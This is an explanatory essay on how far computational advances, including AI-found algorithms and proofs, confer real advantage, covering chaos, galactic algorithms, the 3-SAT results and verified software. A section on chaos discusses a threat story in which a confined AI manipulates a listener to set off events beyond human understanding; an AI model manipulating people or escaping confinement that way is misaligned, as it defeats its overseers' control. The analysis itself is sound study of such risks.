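Experts disagree sharply about how close a proof of P ≠ NP is. Fortnow doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime "by man or machine", and compares AI's attempts to a crowd of cavemen trying to reach the moon. Scott Aaronson, another leading complexity theorist, had never expected proving a lower bound for matrix multiplication to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. OpenAI proved such a bound on 24 November. That moved Aaronson (2026) to write the next day, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, that he felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

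Neither man offers a way to measure the distance. A reader called Patrick objected to Fortnow that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of research within months. He added that people might once have called the Kepler conjecture hopeless too, because a proof has to rule out every possible arrangement of spheres. This is a good reply to the claim that a proof will never come, but it isn't evidence that one will come soon. Fortnow writes that his beliefs have not wavered in the AI age, which is odd given that machines had recently proved several lower bounds that experts had thought out of reach.

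Opinion on whether P ≠ NP has hardly moved. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP was proved. As with the Riemann hypothesis, a proof that P ≠ NP would give whoever had it little leverage, because it would surprise almost nobody. A proof that P = NP would be a great surprise, but Fortnow points out that even then the algorithm might be too slow ever to use.

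### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Predicting a physical system can be impossible even if every equation is known and easy to solve. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error doubles in every period of length T, an initial error e₀ grows after time t to

e(t) = e₀ × 2^(t/T).

A forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size E. Solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

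t = T × log₂(E/e₀).

Suppose that temperature errors double every two days, and that a forecast starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and becomes useless when the error reaches 6.4 degrees. That is a 64-fold increase, or six doublings, so the forecast is useful for 12 days. Making the initial measurement a million times more accurate adds about 20 doublings, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and so extends the forecast by 40 days, to 52. Another 40 days would require another million-fold improvement.

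Heninger (2023) works out the same effect for an idealized pinball table with three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball's path is off by a tiny distance d, the angle at which it hits the curved edge is off by at least d divided by the radius, and the bounce doubles that difference. When the ball reaches the next disk, at least 5 cm away, its path is off by at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5 times d. An error of a millimeter grows to 2.5 cm in two bounces, which is enough to make the ball miss a disk. An error the width of an atom takes 12 bounces to grow that much. Aiming ten million times more precisely therefore gains only ten bounces, and quantum mechanics prevents anyone from aiming much more precisely than that.

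The measurement limits the forecast here. The geometry is simple enough for a school student, so a better mathematician has nothing to add.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Even the 40-day gain in the example is too optimistic for weather. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that errors in small features grow much faster than errors in large ones. An error about a single gust can spoil the forecast of a thundercloud within an hour or so, then the forecast of the storm around it, and after some days the forecast of continent-wide weather systems.

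A simplified version of the calculation shows why this sets a hard limit. Suppose that an error takes five days to spread from features half the size of the largest weather systems to the largest systems themselves. In a standard theory of turbulence, each step down to features half as large takes only 0.63 times as long. The total time is

5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + 1.25 + … = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days.

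The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. If instruments already measured everything down to a thousandth of the largest scale, perfect knowledge of all smaller features would add only about three hours to the forecast. This conclusion depends on how atmospheric motion is distributed across scales. If every step took the same time, better measurement would keep extending the forecast without a fixed limit, at the slow rate of the previous example.

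Weather models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics have given researchers a new way to test how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Testing the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with a Machine Learning Weather Model*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting conditions of forecasts for 2020 by Google DeepMind's GraphCast so that the forecasts better matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the forecasts stayed useful beyond 30 days.

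The adjustment used the later weather, which no forecaster has, so the result is weaker evidence against Lorenz than it looks. The adjusted starting conditions also helped a second model, Pangu-Weather, much less, reducing its error by at most 21%, so part of the adjustment must have compensated for GraphCast's own flaws. *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2023) reports that Pangu-Weather, when given very small initial errors, failed to reproduce the rapid early error growth that physics-based models show. A model without that growth will make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. If GraphCast has the same defect, its 30-day forecasts are weak evidence about the real limit, and the two-week figure remains the best estimate.

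### Whether chaos bounds any intelligence

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize from such examples. Chaotic systems amplify uncertainty exponentially, and some uncertainty always remains, if only at the scale of atoms. So beyond some point, no intelligence can predict what such a system will do, however much computing power it has. Plans depend on predictions, so extra intelligence brings diminishing returns wherever chaos matters. They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behavior unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They admit that nobody knows how much chaos in single neurons affects the whole brain.

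The argument about prediction is sound, and it works well against stories in which an AI starts a long chain of events and then leaves it alone. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one such story, in which a confined AI says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a sequence of events that no human could understand. Each link would have to go as planned, and the AI would have no chance to correct the chain along the way.

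The step from prediction to power is weaker. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the argument proves too much, since people have achieved a great deal despite living among chaotic systems. To show that a superintelligence would do little better, one would have to show that humans have already found nearly all the regularity there is. The reply also points out that people can often control a system without predicting it. A double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) swings chaotically when left alone, but vibrating it fast enough makes it stand upright and stay there.

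Pinball supports this reply. Heninger explains that professional players catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at ramps that return it, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table. According to a comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, their scores have almost no upper limit. The players don't need to predict 12 bounces ahead because they can correct the ball's path every few seconds. This kind of control requires continued access to the system, so an AI could use it only if it can observe and act repeatedly, rather than just give a single forecast.

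It may also be enough to predict averages. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but an insurer only needs to know how often the city floods. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could forecast such statistics better than people can. They add that in some systems the statistics themselves change chaotically, so this approach fails too.

### Approximate answers and easy cases

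There are also ways around computational hardness. One is to accept a good answer instead of the best one. The Max Cut problem is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, but a method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links.

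The Unique Games Conjecture limits how much further this can go. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than one of the main existing techniques does. Now that AI has proved it, guaranteeing 88% for every network is known to be NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no prover will ever find a fast algorithm that does it.

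A guarantee that an algorithm will work on every network has to cover the worst one anyone could construct, but a company usually cares only about its own. The traveling salesman problem asks for the shortest tour through a list of cities. The best known algorithms guaranteed to solve every case take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 85,900 cities is a number with more than 25,000 digits. Yet in 2006 researchers found a tour through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, because their program could exploit regularities in the chip's layout.

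In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow goes further and says that examples of real problems that still need P = NP are running out. He asks what P = NP would make possible, besides breaking codes, that other methods can't already do. Code-breaking is a reasonable exception because cipher designers choose problems to be hard and generate new ones at random for every key, whereas a delivery company's routes depend on what its customers happen to need.

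## Telling a faster algorithm on paper from a faster one on a machine

An algorithm can have a better asymptotic running time than every alternative and still never run faster on any computer, because an asymptotic bound usually doesn't specify how large the input must be before the algorithm is faster. An assessor has to find that size and compare it with the size of the inputs people actually have.

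### The crossover size

Suppose an old algorithm takes nᵃ steps and a new one takes C × nᵇ, where b is smaller than a but the constant C is large. They tie when

C × nᵇ = nᵃ, which gives n = C^(1/(a − b)).

The new algorithm is faster above this crossover size, which is much larger when the exponents are close. If C is 1,000 and the exponents differ by 1, the crossover is at n = 1,000. If they differ by only 0.1, it is at n = 10³⁰.

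Matrix multiplication is the classic example, and it matters commercially because it accounts for most of the computation in training and running AI models. A square matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. The schoolbook method computes each of the n² entries of the answer as a sum of n products, so it needs n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works when the four entries are themselves matrices, so doubling n multiplies the number of multiplications by 7 instead of 8, and the exponent falls from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

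In exchange, Strassen's method needs 18 additions where the schoolbook method needs 4. If additions and multiplications take equally long, applying Strassen's method once to n × n matrices takes 7n³/4 + 11n²/4 operations, against 2n³ − n² for the schoolbook method, so it is faster once n exceeds 15. On real machines the crossover is usually in the hundreds or thousands, because fetching numbers from memory takes longer than adding them. People do multiply matrices of that size, so Strassen's method is useful.

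Later methods lowered the exponent much further. According to *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026), the record before this year's wave of AI results was 2.371339. In August, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered it to 2.371177 with the help of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and improves programs. Even if the constant factor stayed the same, that improvement would save only about 0.2% of the operations on matrices with a million rows.

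Now suppose, for illustration, that an algorithm with exponent 2.371 has a constant 10¹⁰ times larger than Strassen's. The exponents differ by 0.436, so the crossover is at

(10¹⁰)^(1/0.436) ≈ 10²³.

A matrix of that dimension has 10⁴⁶ entries, one for every ten thousand atoms in the Earth.

The true constant is often hard to find, but the formula can also show how large it could be before the new algorithm stops being faster. If nobody will multiply matrices with more than 100,000 rows, the new algorithm is faster only if its constant is less than 100,000^0.436, or about 150, times Strassen's. An assessor can ask the inventors whether their constant is anywhere near that low.

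In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4. That is a huge improvement by the field's standards, but with the same illustrative constant it only lowers the crossover to about 10¹⁸. The original proof was also non-constructive: it showed that fast algorithms exist without producing one. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's release, says the proof gave "no competitive finite matrix size". Human readers fixed this within weeks. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives a constructive proof, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also supplies an algorithm. Anyone can now work out the algorithm's constant, although the crossover may still be astronomical.

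The lower bound that OpenAI proved on 24 November shows that 9/4 is also the best possible exponent. Aaronson recalls colleagues who had been extremely confident that the true value was 2. The proof takes 111 pages, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). It ends the search for better exponents that began with Strassen, but it has almost no bearing on computing practice. Lower bounds on exponents ignore constants too, so this one allows faster programs at every matrix size that people use.

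### Galactic algorithms

The complexity theorists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan popularized the term "galactic algorithm" on their blog in 2010. They meant an algorithm with an excellent asymptotic running time that nobody will ever use, because it becomes faster than the alternatives only on inputs larger than any found on Earth.

Multiplying whole numbers is a second case. The school method takes about n² steps for numbers with n digits. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen reduced this to n × log n × log log n and conjectured that n × log n was the limit. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that limit in 2019 with *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. Their proof uses Fourier transforms in 1,729 dimensions, and the new method applies only to numbers with at least 2^(1729¹²) bits, where the exponent 1729¹² has 39 digits.

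Harvey and van der Hoeven didn't try to make that threshold small, and they hoped that refinements could make the method practical for numbers with "merely billions or trillions of digits". But even if its constant were no worse than its rival's, the method would be at most roughly five times faster at that scale, because the factor it removes, log log n, is only about 5 for a number with a trillion bits. Few people ever multiply numbers that large. So it helps to ask how much time an algorithm could save at best, as well as at what size it becomes faster.

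### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The most dramatic recent case is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n on/off switches can be set to obey every rule in a list. Each rule mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on".

Exhaustive search tries all 2ⁿ settings of n switches. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm whose running time grows like 1.618ⁿ. For 100 switches, that reduces about 10³⁰ steps to about 10²¹, but each extra switch still multiplies the work by a fixed factor. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that this is unavoidable. Formally, the conjecture is that for some constant ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(εn)) steps. Refuting it requires an algorithm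 that eventually beats 2^(εn) for every ε > 0, however small.

OpenAI and Anthropic each announced one on 26 October. Both algorithms take

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n)))

steps, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The square root in the denominator grows without limit, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process, which is a modest amount of computing for such a famous conjecture.

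#### How OpenAI's algorithm works

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea without advanced mathematics. The algorithm counts the good settings, which also shows whether any exist. Counting would be much easier if the puzzle split into independent parts. If 100 switches formed two groups of 50 and no rule mentioned switches from both, one could count the good settings of each group and multiply the two counts. That takes 2 × 2⁵⁰ trials instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Hard puzzles don't split this way because their rules tie all the switches together.

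OpenAI's algorithm therefore replaces the puzzle with a family of puzzles indexed by a number, T. The original puzzle is the one at T = 0. At certain other values of T, some rules depend on different switches, and the puzzle nearly splits into small groups. The count is a polynomial in T, so the algorithm can compute it at those values and use the results to find the count at T = 0.

Dias and Lima give an example with three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Five of the eight settings obey both rules. Switch 2 appears in both rules, so the puzzle doesn't split into independent parts. They then replace switch 2 in the second rule with a blend of (1 − T) parts switch 2 and T parts switch 3. At T = 1 the second rule becomes "3 or 3". Switches 1 and 2 then have three valid settings and switch 3 has one, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3. For other values of T the total is 5 − 2T. Following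 this line back from T = 1, where its value is 3 and its slope is −2, to T = 0 gives the correct count of 5.

On a hard puzzle, no dial position cuts every link. The algorithm lets each group share a few summary numbers with the others, such as how many of its switches are on, and tries every combination of those numbers. It also needs the slope of the curve and higher rates of change, which quickly require a lot of computation. Smaller groups need more summaries, and fewer dial positions need more rates of change. OpenAI's proof shows that the total computation can stay below 2ⁿ, but only slightly below it and only for very large n.

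#### The size at which it wins

Neither running time has an explicit constant in its exponent. When every switch appears in only a few rules, OpenAI's theorem gives the slightly better bound 2^(C × n/√(ln n)), which is less than 2ⁿ only if ln n is greater than C². If C were 3, that would happen at about n = 8,000, which would be very useful. Dias and Lima traced the constant through the proof and found that C is about 600,000 for random puzzles with 4.26 rules per switch, which are among the hardest. For those puzzles, ln n has to exceed 3.6 × 10¹¹, which means the number of switches would have about 160 billion digits.

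In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examines what the algorithm does on smaller inputs. It runs tests to decide whether to use the new method, and below a certain size it always uses exhaustive search. For the version that attains the headline bound, that size is 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (clauses are the conditions the variables must satisfy). This number has more than 39,000 digits, whereas the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. So this version uses exhaustive search on every input that fits into any computer's memory.

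Anthropic's independent algorithm overtakes exhaustive search at a smaller size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) cites a remark in Anthropic's paper that the algorithm's bound beats exhaustive search only when log m is greater than 8,000, where m is the number of clauses. That means at least 10²⁴⁰⁰ clauses. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) attributes a larger figure to Anthropic, 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, though the difference has no practical importance. The larger figure is close to what Majdoddin calculated for the published algorithm on puzzles with one clause per variable.

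| Algorithm | What happens at the threshold | Input size |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, sharper version | It stops being exhaustive search (Szeider) | 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses |
| OpenAI's, sharper version, with few clauses per variable | Its proved running time could first beat exhaustive search (Dias and Lima) | more than 2^(1 billion) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published, with one clause per variable | It beats the best older algorithms (Majdoddin) | 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses |
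| Anthropic's, with Majdoddin's changes, same puzzles | It beats the best older algorithms (Majdoddin) | about 2⁴²⁰ clauses |

The refutation changed complexity theory, though less than the headlines suggested. Hundreds of papers had assumed the hypothesis to show that some other problem has no fast algorithm. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results survive under an older conjecture, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. That conjecture implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, and the new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. A researcher who had given up on finding a fast algorithm for one of those problems therefore has little reason to resume the search.

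Engineers did not need the refutation either, because chip designers already run 3-SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, and those formulas are rarely among the hardest cases.

### Whether an impractical algorithm leads to a practical one

One reply is that the first version of an idea is often bad, but once a proof shows that something is possible, other people may find a better way to do it. The history of linear programming is the best evidence for this.

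A linear program is the problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as profit, under limits such as "at most 40 hours of machine time", where every formula is a weighted sum. In 1947 George Dantzig invented the simplex method, which treats the allowed solutions as a many-sided solid and moves along its edges from corner to corner. It works very well in practice, but in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built examples that make it visit exponentially many corners. At the time, nobody knew whether any algorithm could solve every linear program in polynomial time.

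In 1979 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan proved that linear programming, the problem of finding the best solution within a set of linear limits, can be solved in polynomial time. His ellipsoid method surrounds the possible solutions with an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, and checks whether its center obeys every limit. If it doesn't, the method discards half the ellipsoid and surrounds the rest with a slightly smaller one. The New York Times put the discovery on its front page.

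The ellipsoid method turned out to be very slow. With n variables, each step multiplies the ellipsoid's volume by about e^(−1/(2n)), a reduction of only about 0.05% for 1,000 variables. Gaining one decimal digit of precision in all 1,000 directions means shrinking the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which takes about 4.6 million steps. Each step needs about a million multiplications.

Five years later, Narendra Karmarkar of Bell Labs published a polynomial algorithm that was also fast in practice. It moves through the interior of the solid instead of along its edges. Modern interior-point methods grew out of this work and typically need a few dozen steps even for very large problems. Commercial solvers offer them alongside the simplex method.

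This supports the reply, but less than it seems to. Khachiyan's proof encouraged people to look for better polynomial algorithms, but Karmarkar found his through a different idea from the ellipsoid method. The simplex method had also solved typical linear programs easily for thirty years, so people already had good reason to expect a fast algorithm. And although the ellipsoid method was slow, people could run it on a small problem and watch it work. That isn't possible with an algorithm that just does exhaustive search on every input that would fit in the universe.

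Other theoretical advances have changed little in practice. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first polynomial-time method that tests with certainty, and without unproven assumptions, whether a number is prime. More than twenty years later, programs that generate encryption keys still use older, randomized tests, because those are much faster and almost never wrong. Researchers kept lowering the exponent in the running time of matrix multiplication for more than half a century after Strassen's algorithm, but the practical methods are still mostly Strassen's and its close relatives.

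Within days of the announcement, Majdoddin lowered the crossover of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm from 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, with Claude models doing much of the work. But 2⁴²⁰ is still about 10¹²⁶. He also proved, in a simplified model of running time, that no algorithm built on the same kind of grid as the known ones can give a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. Refining these algorithms therefore won't make them practical. A practical algorithm would need a new idea, as linear programming did, and the refutation doesn't indicate what that idea might be.

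### Algorithms that did pay

The fast Fourier transform is an example of a practical breakthrough. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies. Computing it directly takes about n² multiplications for n samples. The fast version transforms the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples separately, then combines the results in about n steps. It splits each half the same way, so the total is about n × log₂ n steps. For a million samples, this is some 50,000 times less work. The constant factor is small, so the method already helps at 64 samples, where it replaces 4,096 steps with 384.

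James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform in 1965. The physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for it because he wanted to detect Soviet nuclear tests in seismometer recordings. It now runs in radios, medical scanners and phones. An algorithm can confer leverage in principle, since a government that had kept this one secret in 1965 could have analyzed signals that its rivals could not process. Publication made the method available to those rivals too.

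Optimization solvers improved through hundreds of small changes. The German mathematician Martin Grötschel gave the example of a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster computers contributed a factor of about 1,000 to this 43-million-fold speed-up, and better algorithms contributed a factor of about 43,000.

A single example can mislead, and a broader comparison gives smaller speedups. Koch, Berthold and colleagues found in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) that better algorithms had made linear programming about 9 times faster over those two decades. For problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to buy, the factor was about 50. Hardware contributed a factor of about 20 in both cases. These averages leave out problems that the old programs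 couldn't solve in any reasonable time, and for a company with such a problem the gain was much larger than a factor of 50.

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson asked how typical such progress is. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) they traced 113 families of algorithms, each of which solves one kind of problem, through textbooks and more than a thousand research papers. About half the families had improved little or not at all since their first algorithm. At the other extreme, 14% had improved so much that hardware could not compare. The size of the problem made a big difference:

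| Input size | Share of families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 30% |
| 1 billion | 43% |

Sherry and Thompson worked mainly from asymptotic running times, so their figures probably overstate the gains from algorithms with large constant factors. Even so, fewer than half of the algorithm families improved faster than hardware for problems with a billion items. If an AI is reported to have found a better algorithm for an unnamed problem, the gain is therefore probably modest, with a small chance that it is enormous.

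### AlphaEvolve and gains in production

AlphaEvolve has produced both kinds of result, in mathematics and in Google's own operations. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the user supplies a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes to the code, the scoring program tests each new version, and the system builds on the best ones.

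AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where using Strassen's trick twice takes 49. Applied repeatedly to larger matrices, the method gives an exponent of log₄ 48, or about 2.79. It was the first improvement in this setting in 56 years, but each round saves at most one multiplication in 49, or 2%, and extra additions can easily cancel that saving. The method also uses complex numbers, and multiplying two of them takes at least three real multiplications. A month later, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found a 48-multiplication method that doesn't need complex numbers.

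The changes that saved money were much less famous. AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. These would otherwise sit idle because a machine has run out of memory but still has free processors, or the reverse. When Google announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, the rule had been running for more than a year.

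AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips. This made one important routine in the training of Gemini 23% faster, but reduced the total training time by only 1%. These figures are consistent if the routine took about 5% of the total time, in which case even an infinitely fast version would have saved only 5%. We can't tell how much a faster component helps without knowing its share of the total running time.

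None of these savings required a theorem. Google's engineers could time the routine and test the scheduling rule on past workloads, which is closer to programming than to proving hard theorems. A model that is better at proving theorems helps here mainly if it is also better at programming.

### What a constant factor is worth to its owner

One way to value a speed-up is by how long a rival would have to wait for hardware that makes up the difference. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every two years, a speed-up by a factor of k is equivalent to a wait of 2 × log₂ k years. Another way is by how much larger a problem the owner can now solve in the same time, which depends on how the running time grows with the size of the problem.

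| Speed-up | Wait for hardware | Larger input if time grows as n³ | Larger input if time grows as 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.007 (about the data-center saving) | 1 week | 0.2% | none |
| 1.23 (the Gemini routine) | 7 months | 7% | none |
| 50 (solvers, 2001 to 2020) | 11 years | 3.7 times | 5 more variables |
| 50,000 (Fourier transform, a million samples) | 31 years | 37 times | 15 more variables |

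The last column shows why constant-factor speedups do little against truly exponential problems. If breaking a cipher requires trying 2¹²⁸ keys, a machine a thousand times faster still needs as long as the original machine would take to try about 2¹¹⁸.

Small gains can still save a large company a lot of money. If it spends $50 billion on computing, a 0.7% saving is worth about $350 million. But this isn't leverage, because a rival can get the same computing power by buying slightly more machines. The saving is also worth much less to a small firm than to Google, so it mostly strengthens companies that already have enormous amounts of hardware.

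Karmarkar's algorithm shows how hard it is to hold on to even a large gain. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, gained little from the discovery, although customers gained a lot. It patented the method and sold it with a special computer as KORBX, for up to 8.9 million dollars, but found few buyers. Other researchers soon published their own interior-point methods, and the competition pushed developers of the simplex method to make their programs much faster.

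A constant factor matters more when there is a deadline. A forecast of tomorrow's weather is useless if it takes two days to compute, so a threefold speed-up can make an unusable model usable. The advantage lasts only until rivals get the algorithm or can afford three times as many machines, since many calculations can be spread over more machines.

A large lead would most plausibly come from many small gains at once. A hundred improvements that each make the same whole program 5% faster multiply to a speedup of about 130 times, or 14 years of hardware progress at the rate in the table. Solver developers needed decades to accumulate gains like that, and rivals could keep up because the developers published many of their ideas or changed employers. A company whose AI found a hundred such improvements in a month could be far ahead before anyone noticed. AlphaEvolve's published savings at Google,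 of 0.7% and 1%, are far smaller than that combined gain.

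## Checking that the proved model matches the real system

A program with a computer-checked proof of correctness can still fail, because the proof applies to a mathematical description of the program and its surroundings. Suppose a program checks a password of eight lowercase letters and has been proved to accept only the right one. There are 26⁸ possible passwords, or about 209 billion. But if the program compares the letters one by one and stops at the first mistake, it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the difference can find each letter in turn, with at most 26 tries per letter and 208 in total. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover how long the program takes to run.

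*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) distinguishes between two such gaps. A requirement gap lies between what people want and the specification, the formal statement of what the system should do. A model gap lies between the real world and the conditions used to evaluate the system. For example, a storage program has a requirement gap if nobody wrote down that it must save arbitrary values, and a model gap if its testers tried only predictable ones. The password program has both gaps. Its specification should have required it to reveal nothing about the password, but even with that requirement, a model without a clock couldn't have exposed the leak. The paper argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed. Verified software has a long enough record to help show how much damage these gaps do in practice.

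### seL4

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, so a bug there can undermine everything else. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the Isabelle proof assistant to prove that the 8,700 lines of C in their kernel behave exactly as an abstract specification prescribes. They first proved that a detailed design meets the specification, then that the C code follows the design. Most of the work in the first step went into invariants, facts that every operation must preserve. One invariant is that if object x refers to object y, the kernel can also get from y back to x, which lets it find and remove every reference to an object before deleting it.

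The proof, with its libraries, came to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, 11 of them spent on seL4 itself and the rest on reusable tools. Student projects using the kernel and other early work had already uncovered 16 defects in the C code. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple typing errors, and some of the simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

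According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's verified code since 2009. In the same period, the project's developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These results are self-reported, but they include the failures.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists those places. The main ones are:

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
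| About 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM chips) are correct | A mistake on the way into or out of the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of startup code are correct | The kernel begins in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | A faulty chip, tampering or a cosmic ray that changes memory |
| Other devices don't misuse direct access to memory | A network card overwrites the kernel |
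| The model includes every channel through which secrets could leak | An attacker measures how long operations take |

The developers know the last assumption is false. Their proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing, which is also the password program's weakness.

The specification may be wrong too. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could describe their result as a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They reply that the specification is a third the size of the C code and much easier to think about. This is a good reply for a small kernel, but the project still runs tests to check that the specification describes what the developers intended.

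### Where verified programs fail

Outsiders have also looked for bugs in verified software. A compiler translates a program into machine code, and CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that most of the translation is correct. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it against ordinary compilers in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They used a tool called Csmith to generate random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the outputs of the compiled programs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

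Csmith found 281 bugs in the two main open-source compilers, GCC and LLVM. At least 124 of them were in the middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster. Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage after about six years of processor time, but six bugs in an unverified early stage made CompCert silently produce wrong code. One of these made CompCert treat −1 as a very large positive number, and therefore as greater than 1.

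CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor also had a gap. It left out the 16-bit limit on one field of an instruction, which can't hold a number below −32,768. CompCert put −44,432 in that field, and the assembler rejected the instruction, as CompCert's developers had assumed it would.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three verified programs that keep copies of the same data on several computers. They found 16 bugs:

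| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | With incompatible libraries, the tool could accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when only part of one did |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers agree on the data. Even mature unverified systems have many protocol bugs. The bugs that the researchers did find were in the proofs' assumptions. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the pattern is the same in seL4 and CompCert.

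This is useful to a defender because the specification and connecting code are typically only a few hundred lines long. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing kit for those lines that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. An attacker can also use the list of assumptions to decide where to start looking.

### The attack on a proved Wi-Fi protocol

Sometimes two parts of a system are each proved secure, but the proofs don't cover how the parts work together. WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi from the mid-2000s, has a handshake in which a phone and a router agree on a secret key, and an encryption method that uses the key. Researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake keeps the key secret. Others proved the encryption secure as long as it never uses the same combination of key and packet number twice. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to make a phone reuse a combination.

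The third message of the handshake makes the phone install the key and set its packet counter to zero. If the router receives no acknowledgment, it sends the message again, and the phone reinstalls the key and resets the counter. An attacker can therefore make the phone encrypt new packets with counter values it has already used just by blocking the acknowledgment.

An example with single digits shows why this breaks the encryption. The cipher derives a secret digit from the key and the packet number, here 9, and adds it to the message, keeping only the last digit. A message of 3 is sent as 2, because 3 + 9 = 12. An attacker who guesses that the message was 3 can work out that the secret digit is 9. If the phone uses 9 again and sends 5, the attacker knows the next message is 6, because 6 + 9 = 15. Soviet agencies made the same mistake when they reused their one-time pads.

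KRACK Attacks, Vanhoef's website about the attack, explains that both properties proved about the handshake remain true: the attacker never learns the key and can't forge handshake messages. The proof didn't model key installation. In *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that people had examined the handshake and the encryption protocol closely, but apparently nobody had examined them together.

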